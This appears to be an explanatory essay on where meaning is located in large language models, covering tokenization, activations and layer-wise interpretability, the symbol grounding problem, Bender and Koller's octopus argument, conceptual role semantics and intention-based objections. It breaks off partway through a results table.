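# Where meaning and representation are located in large language model systems

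## What is being asked when we ask where a model's meaning is?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People ask it questions and take its replies to be about rivers, laws or illnesses, although the program computes only with numbers. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what connects the replies to the world. Some look to the text developers train the model on, others to the sentences it produces, the numbers inside it, or its exchange with the person asking.

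A short exchange shows how they differ. A user types "Which river runs through Cairo?" and the model answers "The Nile."

### From the question to the answer

The history of that answer begins with the training text. Developers gather an enormous quantity of writing, in which many people who have seen the Nile, or have read about it, mention it alongside Cairo. Software cuts this writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then consists of one task: given a run of tokens, assign a probability to every token that could come next. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

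P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and x_T the last. Suppose a document contains the words "Cairo stands on the banks of the Nile". At the second "the", the model computes probabilities for the next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make "Nile" slightly more likely in that position. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of such training for the open model of the same name.

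After training, a model keeps its weights but has no access to the training documents. It can still reproduce some of their wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's 3.2 billion training documents for word-for-word matches with its output. When the model produced a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle being built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same run of words in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Even a perfect match for a sentence about Cairo and the Nile would therefore not show how the model arrived at its answer.

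The user's question also reaches the model as tokens. If each word and the question mark count as one token each, there are six. The model gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever that token occurs, and then updates the vector through a series of processing stages called layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. The Cairo question would produce a grid of activations with 6 columns and 34 rows, holding about half a million numbers.

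Layers change the vectors mainly through a mechanism called attention, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The "Cairo" column can therefore take in information from "river" and "runs through", and the last column can draw on the whole question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the vector at the start as encoding little beyond the identity of its token, and the vector at the end as leading directly to the next-token prediction. A fixed matrix turns that final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

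Several experiments show what happens in between, though they use questions other than the one about Cairo. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) translated the activations at each layer into the word they would predict if processing stopped there. At the first layer of one model, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. In the Cairo case, the last column at an early layer would probably translate to a word like "the".

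In the closest parallel, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu gave Gemma the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin" with 92% probability. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but their translation tool ranked it highly in the "Dallas" column from layer 6. In the last column, the tool gave "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" after that.

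The parts of a question also take effect at different depths. In the controlled prompts of *Relation Before Entity* (2026), information about the relation began to control the output at the last token 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity did. This suggests that in the Cairo example, the last column would favor river names in general before it favored the Nile. Information about the entity is available much earlier in the entity's own column. Zahedi and colleagues could change an answer from Moscow to Tokyo by replacing the activation at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan, but this stopped working at layer 22, because later columns had already taken in the information about the country.

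Finally, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, say "The", adds it to the input and runs the model again to get "Nile". The words appear on a screen, and someone who reads English takes them to be about a river in Egypt. No earlier step involved the river, or even a picture of it. This observation is the starting point for the grounding problem, which is the question of how symbols learned only from other symbols could connect to things.

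### What else is in the product

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes it as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. Given the bare question about Cairo, it might continue with a question about Khartoum, as a printed quiz would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was trained further on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, then on tasks with rewards, many of them for answers that a program could check. Post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the base model. The difference in the amount of text is far larger. For the earlier model that Liu and colleagues examined, the post-training documents contain 1.6 billion tokens out of 4.6 trillion, or roughly one in 2,900.

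Researchers disagree about whether such a small addition matters for meaning. Schüle argued in 2024 that it mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representation of language largely unchanged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of research on the company's Claude models, gives reason to doubt that the representation is largely unchanged. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, internal patterns linked to the words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the post-trained model while it was still processing the user's message. In the base model, they appeared only once the reply had begun. This kind of pattern existed before post-training, but post-training changed when the patterns appeared and what they tracked.

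Users rarely deal with a model alone. If the next question is "How long is it?", the product gives the model the earlier exchange along with the new question, so that the model has the context to interpret "it". Many products also run a search and place the retrieved pages in the prompt, so "Nile" may come from a web page and not from the weights. Others let the model call a calculator, run code or consult a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask which part of such a system would bear content: the base model, a planning component, or the temporary state of the whole system. "The model's meaning" is therefore ambiguous even before we choose a theory of meaning.

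### Meaning, content and what fixes them

The word "meaning" covers at least three things. One is conventional meaning. In English, "the Nile" names a certain river, whoever says it. Another is what a speaker means on an occasion. A tenant who looks at a flooded cellar and says "Ah, the Nile" is telling the landlord about the plumbing. The landlord understands by working out the tenant's communicative intention, which is what the tenant is trying to get across. The third is what an internal state is about. That state could be a thought of the Nile that someone never puts into words, or possibly an activation in a model. In people, one kind of meaning can easily occur without another, and an argument that a model lacks one does not show that it lacks the others. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution, in the other direction, that internal states could have content in a system that has no mind and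 understands no language.

A vehicle is the item that carries a meaning, and its content is what it is about or expresses. The pixels that spell "The Nile" are a vehicle, and the French "le Nil" is another vehicle with the same content. Content has a standard of correctness, which is why "The Tigris" would have been a wrong answer and not just a different one. Millière and Buckner observe that machine learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely, for any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. Such a pattern has no obvious way of being wrong, and theories of representation are attempts to specify what else it would need to count as a representation in the stricter sense.

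The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes two kinds of theory of meaning. A semantic theory specifies what expressions mean, for example that "the Nile" names the Nile. A metasemantic theory explains what makes them mean that. The dispute over the model's answer is mostly metasemantic, because nearly everyone reads the answer the same way. People agree that the words would name the river if they named anything, but disagree about whether they do, and why.

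Much of that dispute is about where the meaning comes from. The blue line on a map of Egypt has derived meaning, since it stands for the Nile only because people draw and read maps that way. A traveler's thought about the river seems to need no outside interpreter, and philosophers call such meaning intrinsic. Derived meaning is still real meaning, because the map can be wrong about where the river bends and can mislead travelers who trust it.

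Theories also divide over reference and conceptual role. Reference is the relation between "the Nile" and the actual water. Conceptual role is the concept's place among other concepts: the Nile is a river, it flows north, it has a delta, boats can sail on it. Someone who has only heard the name in a quiz can refer to the Nile while knowing almost none of this. "Perpetual motion machine", an example that Millière and Buckner take from Piantadosi and Hill, has a rich conceptual role but refers to nothing. Text is full of evidence about how words relate to one another, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, according to distributional semantics, those relations determine what a word means. It is less clear that statistical relations among words amount to the inferences that conceptual role theorists have in mind.

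### Four places to look

If the meaning is in the training text, "Nile" names the river in the model's answer because the people who wrote about Egypt used it to name the river. On this view, the model passes the word on, somewhat as a library or a printing press does, and any meaning the answer has is derived from what those people wrote.

Someone who locates meaning in the output would say that "The Nile" is a true reply to the question by the conventions of English, whatever mechanism produced it. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists Cappelen and Dever, and Grindrod, among the philosophers who allow that outputs have content even if the system has no mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that outputs have no literal meaning because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have.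 On their view, a reader who learns something true about Cairo from the reply has learned it from a string with no meaning of its own.

The internal states are a different kind of candidate because readers never see them. A pattern in the last column might itself be about the Nile, even if the connection dropped before any words appeared. In the Dallas example, if the "Texas" activation has content, that content cannot consist in how readers interpret the answer, because the answer is only "Austin".

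Another candidate is the exchange between prompt and model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that outputs are not "fixed meanings waiting inside the model" and that the interaction of prompt and model brings them about. A mild form of this view is hard to deny. "The Nile" expresses a claim about Cairo only when it follows a question about Cairo, and it would express a different claim after "Where do these crocodiles live?" The stronger view, that there was no meaning at all before the prompt, needs further argument. Fragments in human conversation also depend on the question before them, but "Nile" is the name of a river whatever the question.

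Some of these answers are compatible because they respond to different questions. The training text may explain why the word names that river, and the conventions of English settle whether the reply is true. An activation may explain why the model produced this name instead of "Tigris", and the user's question fixes which claim the two words make. Accounts conflict when they give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, one account holds that words inherited from human writers are enough for literal meaning, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that literal meaning requires the right intentions.

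### Søgaard's map of positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the published views by two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, and is close to conceptual role. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and the world, or some representation of it. Søgaard finds five standard positions and proposes a sixth.

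| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | What would secure reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | No | Nothing |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Internal causes: the model's internal states have a structure similar to that of what they represent |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | External causes: the model belongs to a chain of communication that reaches back to the things named |
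| 5 | Yes | In chatbots only | External causes: training on feedback from people |
| 6 (Søgaard) | Yes | Yes | Internal and external causes together |

Søgaard assigns John Searle and, more recently, Bender and Koller to position 1, and Piantadosi and Hill to position 2. Position 3 includes Søgaard's own earlier work and Ellie Pavlick's. Mandelkern and Linzen are at position 4, as are Lederman and Mahowald, although Søgaard grants that the last two may have no view on whether models understand anything. Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière are at position 5. Coelho Mollo and Millière fit it imperfectly because, although their main argument relies on post-training, they also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough.

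A "yes" under reference can also mean less than it seems to. For position 3, Søgaard claims evidence only for a weak form, in which the model's internal states line up with another representation of the world, such as one computed from images. The map also hardly includes the user who asked about Cairo. People appear in it as authors, developers and givers of feedback, so it has no row for the view that meaning arises in the exchange itself.

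## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only other strings. Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the learner knows no other language either. To such a learner the characters are just shapes, and looking up more entries never connects a shape to a horse or a river.

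A Chinese speaker can use the same dictionary because they already know what many of the words stand for. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that Harnad asked how symbols could have intrinsic meaning, rather than meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, in which the senses produce analog copies of things, the system reduces these copies to the features that distinguish a category, and the categories ground a basic set of symbols. Combining those symbols supplies the rest of the language, so someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a definition.

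Harnad therefore required only that some words be connected to the world outside the dictionary. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a person must learn through such a connection before they can learn the rest from definitions. A learner with only text cannot learn any words this way.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the problem to language models. (NLU is natural language understanding.) By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. By meaning they mean a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

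M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents that speakers can use those expressions to convey. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning in a language such as English. Conventional meanings also connect to something outside language, since there must be some way to check whether a sentence is true of a given world.

1. A language model's training data contains only form.
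2. Meaning connects form to something that is not form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover that connection, whether M or C.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The first premise holds almost by definition for a base model trained on text. The second is a choice about how to use the word "meaning", and critics reject it. Bender and Koller support the third with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

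The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. This satisfies A only because A supplies the meaning. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it cannot connect the words "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

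Bender and Koller give a parallel thought experiment about code. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, with no examples of them running, and then has to produce a program's output. They admit that the task is unfair and say that this is the point, because the training data lacks what the task requires.

### What later models overturned

The octopus argument came with predictions. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it never produced "eight". They wrongly argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2020 and also trained only to predict text, could do such sums, and by 2022 some models could solve complex quantitative problems. Current assistants can also give sensible advice about bears and work out what a short program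 will print.

Many of these successes do not count against the argument as Bender and Koller stated it. Assistants are post-trained on human ratings and checked answers, and many are also trained on images. Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems trained on such data. They even treat unit tests, which programmers write to check that code gives the right result, as partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them. The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-3's sums.

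When a model succeeds at a task it was predicted to fail, it may have learned meaning from form, or the task may not have required meaning. Bender and Koller anticipated this choice in the case of translation. If systems trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on matched sentences, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. A defender who says the same of every task gives up the octopus argument's claim that a system trained only on form will eventually respond in a way that reveals its lack of understanding. The remaining argument is closer to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives perfect replies by following a rulebook. Successful behavior can't refute that argument, because it doesn't depend on any failure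 in behavior.

The third premise, however, lost some support. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the deception. Søgaard answers that models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they must predict what comes next in some way that takes less storage. Researchers still dispute whether that way involves meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

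### What the company of words reveals

The octopus learns from an old linguistic idea, the distributional hypothesis, which Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s. It holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Suppose the octopus counts how often three words from the cable appear near four others (the numbers are made up):

| | eat | ripe | tie | strong |
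|---|---|---|---|---|
| coconut | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| mango | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| rope | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Multiplying their matching entries, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths gives this cosine. For "coconut" and "mango" the sum is 8×8 + 4×6 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 88, and the lengths are 9 and 10, so the cosine is 88/90, or about 0.98. For "coconut" and "rope" it is 4/45, or about 0.09. The octopus can now tell that coconuts are more like mangoes than like ropes, without having seen any of them. Language models learn their vectors by prediction instead of counting, but words that people use in similar ways also end up close together.

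If someone replaced all seven words with nonsense syllables, every cosine would stay the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about the whole training text. If the people who wrote it had spoken a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings, training would have produced the same weights, provided the statistics of the text were unchanged.

That condition is hard to meet. If "coconut" meant rope, people would write about tying coconuts, and the first row of the table would look different. Text therefore rules out many interpretations of its words, but not one under which people would have written exactly the same things. Text also records the world unevenly, because writers leave out what readers already know. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are common but rarely described that way in print.

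Distributional evidence can go further than Harnad's dictionary example suggests. Søgaard points to systems that build one set of word vectors from text in one language and another set from text in a second language, then align the two sets by their shape to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. With enough Chinese and English text, a learner who already knew English could work out many Chinese words this way, but a learner who knew neither language could only match words between the two.

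### A mathematical test

Bender and Koller's third premise is about how much information text contains, and Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized a version of it in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from unit tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3; assert x == 3` expects the two sides of the assertion to be equal, so a large body of code contains indirect evidence about the values of its expressions. Sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" play a similar role in English.

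Their imaginary learner gets better evidence than any real text would provide. It can ask whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context κ, and it always receives a correct answer:

answer(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

⟦e | κ⟧ stands for the value of expression e in context κ. The learner never sees this value. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a representation of each expression. A separate program, which cannot ask questions, must then tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

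The learner can always succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple sums are an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal in value to its target, and represents the target by that string's position. "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all receive the same position, and "9" receives another. This sorts expressions perfectly into groups of equal value, but it doesn't connect the group containing "8" with any set of eight things.

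A learner is no longer guaranteed to succeed when an expression's value can change with context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of languages based on the programming language Python. Each program contains a number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. The value of M is fixed within each language but hidden from the learner, and in one language it is infinite. If the learner checks values of n up to 1,000 and the function returns True every time, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. The learner would build the same representations in both cases, although the two languages give different results at n = 1,001. Checking more values doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be a finite number larger than any value checked.

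This limits a learner with finite evidence, but the limit doesn't seem specific to text. Someone who could run the programs but not look up M would face the same limit. The standard is also strict, since a single mistake in any context counts as failure. If n has an upper bound, the learner can quickly find out what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect the task to be harder there, if anything, partly because the meaning of a word such as "that" can depend on surroundings the text never mentions.

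### Meaning without reference

The arguments so far have treated meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume this without showing it. They defend conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts.

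Many words have no referent. "Justice" and "wit" don't refer to any object. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists, and can reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. Theories based on reference have trouble even with ordinary objects like postage stamps. Stamps could be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents cannot determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

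On this view, text is rich evidence of meaning because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare the learner's task to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of one of them over time. This result makes intuitions about what the octopus could never work out less trustworthy, though it does not show that text is a sufficient record of human concepts. They treat whether a particular model has the right relations as an empirical question, to be answered by examining its internal states, because neither the training data nor the training task can settle it.

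Some of their examples prove less than they seem to. A person who knows what aphids and accordions are can understand "aphid-sized accordion", which is how Harnad thought ungrounded words could get meaning from grounded ones. "Justice" is harder for Harnad to explain, because it is not obvious which perceptible things its meaning could be built from.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. They agree with Bender and Koller that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the rest of the concept is enough to count as meaning.

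### What Block asked of the theory

Piantadosi and Hill draw on the philosopher Ned Block, whose account of conceptual roles has stricter requirements than theirs. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) lists eight things a theory of meaning should explain to be useful to psychology. Block defines an expression's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other expressions to link sensory input to behavior.

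Inference is central to that definition. For Block, the arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" means "if … then" if the sentence has the right effects inside the system. Together with "Felix is a cat", it should tend to produce "Felix is an animal", and together with "Felix is not an animal", it should tend to block "Felix is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill set a lower bar, saying that a model has acquired important pieces of a role once it assigns a high probability to stamps being affixed to letters for delivery. But making something probable is different from inferring it. "Salt" makes "pepper" a likely next word, but the presence of salt doesn't imply that there is pepper. Showing that a model has roles in Block's sense requires showing which of its internal states cause which others, and why.

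Linking concepts to sensory input and behavior is harder still for a model that only reads and writes text. Even if we count its input as perception and its output as action, its concept of red would lack the connections to seeing and sorting red things that are part of the concept's role in humans.

Block first requires an account of how meaning relates to reference and truth, which internal roles alone cannot provide even for people. Block uses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different substance, XYZ. A person there could match someone here in every internal respect and still refer to XYZ with the word "water". Block therefore adds an external factor, perhaps a causal link, to connect a concept to its referent. Fred Dretske had objected that no amount of cranking makes ice cream unless someone puts the cream in, and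 Block replies that a two-factor theory includes the cream. For a text-trained model, the external factor would have to come from somewhere other than the relations among its states, possibly from chains of use that connect its words to the people who wrote the text.

The theory does better on another requirement, explaining how derived meaning, like that of words on a page, relates to the intrinsic meaning of representations in a brain. If an activation had the right conceptual role, the internal part of its meaning would not depend on anyone interpreting the output. But Block was willing to settle for a theory that covered only human meaning, so extending the theory to language models needs a separate argument.

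### When every belief counts

A conceptual role can also include too many inferences. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "tiger", and therefore also by "cage", "zoo" and every other word connected to it. This view, called holism, implies that any change of belief changes the meaning of everything a person says. By the same standard, a language model would hardly ever mean the same thing from one training step to the next, since each step adjusts its weights.

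One way out is to count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (1996), Block gives the example of "bachelor", which might just mean "man who has never married". It is hard to say why that connection is part of the meaning while "tigers are dangerous" is only a belief about tigers. The traditional answer is that some sentences are true by meaning alone, but the philosopher W. V. O. Quine challenged this idea. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) mentions the alternative of counting only the rules of use that explain the other rules.

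Block guessed in 1986 that a scientific theory would replace "same meaning" with degrees of similarity. This fits language models, whose vectors can be more or less similar to each other. It also fits Piantadosi and Hill's point that "water" was meaningful before anyone knew about H₂O and that its meaning became richer afterward. On this view, "Does the model have the concept of a postage stamp?" has no yes-or-no answer unless someone sets a threshold.

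Mistakes are also a problem for conceptual role semantics. One of GPT-2's continuations was "Three plus five equals seven". If a word's role in GPT-2 fixes its meaning there, this could be a wrong answer about addition or a correct answer about some other operation that "plus" stands for. Saul Kripke raised this puzzle about people, and Block lists it among the difficulties for conceptual role semantics. Without a way to separate errors from differences in meaning, we can't use the theory to tell when a model is wrong. Block calls it more a framework for a theory than an actual theory.

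### The AND-gate

Logical words ought to be the easiest to learn from text, since a word like "and" does not name anything. Its role consists of a few rules: given the statements A and B, we can infer "A and B", and given "A and B", we can infer each statement. If a model follows these rules, it seems to mean the same thing by "and" as people do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the rules, and even that models follow them, but deny that this is enough for a model's "and" to express conjunction. An AND-gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. This matches the truth table for "and", but the 1s and 0s might be high and low voltage, or a bright and a dim light, and a circuit with this structure is not necessarily doing logic. They conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the strings on either side express propositions, and they hold that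 a model's strings do not.

The gate is even more ambiguous than they say. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

Defenders of conceptual roles can partly answer the AND-gate example. The rules for "and" concern which sentences a system goes on to produce, whereas a gate produces no sentences. These rules distinguish "and" from "or", since A follows from "A and B" but not from "A or B". In a model, "and" also interacts with "not", "if" and many sentences about cats, stamps and other things, and Piantadosi and Hill say explicitly that a symbol means "and" only through its interactions with other symbols. But this answer assumes that the model's strings count as sentences, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny because they think a model lacks the necessary intentions. The AND-gate example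 therefore shows that a small piece of structure cannot fix a meaning by itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need their argument about intentions to show that a model's "and" is meaningless.

### What the octopus gets from the cable

Theories differ on how much the octopus has learned about coconuts. On Harnad's account, it could learn the word "coconut" from messages if its senses had already grounded enough other words, but they have grounded none. Bender and Koller say it learns only a reflection of meaning, which might help it learn actual meaning if it also had evidence of what A and B intended. On Merrill and colleagues' account, it could learn from ideal messages which expressions stand for the same thing, but not what that thing is, and only if what the expressions stand for never changes with context.

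Piantadosi and Hill would credit the octopus with much more. On their view, it could know that coconuts grow on palms, that people crack them open and drink from them, and that A can launch them from a catapult. On Block's two-factor theory, this knowledge would be at most the internal part of the meaning, and only if the octopus reasons with these connections and doesn't just use them to predict words.

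In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) present a formal model in which people are linked directly to the world through experience and language models are not. They conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. In the octopus example, A and B had seen coconuts, and their messages would have been different if they had not. If reference can pass from one user of a word to the next, their contact with coconuts might be enough for "coconut" to refer to coconuts even when the octopus sends the word.

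## Are a model's sentences meaningless if nobody intends anything by them?

Imagine that the octopus sends A the message "There is a bat in the palm tree." A and B have used "bat" both for the animal and for the thing people hit balls with. If B had sent the message, A could ask which kind B had in mind, but the octopus may not have had either in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the octopus's sentence has no literal meaning, and they say this of everything a language model writes. Their argument has four steps:

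1. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and people could interpret any string in countless ways.
2. What a string literally says on a given occasion depends partly on the intentions and beliefs of whoever produces it.
3. Language models lack intentions and beliefs of the right kind.
4. So nothing settles what a model's output says, and the output has no literal meaning.

The link between meaning and intention comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 account, which Leighton summarizes in *Do LLMs Speak?*. On this account, to mean something, a speaker must intend the audience to respond in a certain way, intend them to recognize that intention, and intend this recognition to be part of why they respond. Someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, even if everyone runs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require less of a speaker than Grice did, but they apply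 their requirement to what the sentence itself says as well as to what the speaker means by it.

### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker called Sita, who sees something caught in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a baseball bat. Her listeners can see this, so they assume she is talking about a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. They conclude that her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

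Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. The truth of "Malik is quite tall" depends on whom he is compared with. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, the sentence is true compared with other five-year-olds but false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the speaker's intention determines the interpretation in each case, and that a model has no such intention.

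They briefly make an exception for a model that takes its comparison from the user's prompt. This exception could apply widely, because assistants nearly always write in reply to a prompt. If a question about five-year-olds can determine what "tall" means in the answer, a question about flying mammals could presumably determine what "bat" means.

So far, the argument applies only to expressions with several possible interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend it to all words by pointing out that every language's conventions are arbitrary, so a speaker must somehow pick out one set. In Canadian English "boot" means footwear, but in British English it can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But she can't mean just anything. In Toronto she couldn't use the word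 for part of a car, because she would have no reason to expect her listeners to understand.

The argument depends heavily on this extension. Ambiguity alone would leave a model's sentence with too many meanings rather than none. "A bat is stuck in the window" implies that something is stuck in the window, whichever kind of bat it concerns. To conclude that the sentence means nothing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need to claim that only an intention can make the string a sentence of English. The "boot" example shows that an intention can determine which of two sets of conventions applies, but it doesn't rule out that something else could.

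### Intentions without conscious thought

People rarely think about conventions when they speak, and small children can talk without having the concept of one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which a speaker may be unable to put into words. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in having concepts that correspond to its expressions, including one for the flying animal and another for baseball bats. Her implicit intention consists in a causal link between thought and word, so she intends the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

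This answers some common objections to Grice. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie. The child surely has no intentions about the recognition of intentions, but the child's desire for the cookie explains the word, and that may be all an implicit intention requires.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models fall short even of this standard:

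- **Tokens:** Software divides text into frequent strings of letters, such as "ea", which often aren't units of meaning.
- **Type of data:** The same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, so it has no way to encode that its vectors stand for language.
- **Training:** Developers train the model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.
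- **Sampling:** The choice of each token is partly random. When Sita gives someone directions to New York University, she may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same thought. A model chooses among tokens that could lead to quite different answers.

None of these reasons is decisive. Human listeners also have to find the words in a continuous signal, and Stone and Stojnić (2026) note in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". A network trained on English ends up with different weights from one trained on proteins, even if the two start out alike. The randomness is optional, because developers can set a model to always choose the most probable token. The point about training is stronger, but a system trained to predict words might come to represent what they mean because this improves its predictions.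 Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

### One vector for "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. Experiments can test this claim directly. If it is true, no state involving that vector could determine which one the model's sentence is about.

This is true of a token's starting vector, but as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, later processing can give "bank" different vectors in "central bank" and "river bank". Older systems such as word2vec had only one fixed vector for each word. Even that contained some information about the different senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that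 the senses can be approximately recovered from it. If 80% of the uses of "bank" in some text concerned money and 20% concerned rivers, the vector would be roughly:

v(bank) ≈ 0.8 × v(money sense) + 0.2 × v(river sense)

This sum is the same in every sentence, so we need to look at the activations in later layers to see which sense is in use.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared activations for the same word in pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief." The comparison used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine and equals 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. The control was the same measurement for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat."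 The figures are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

| Model and material | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, words with two senses | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
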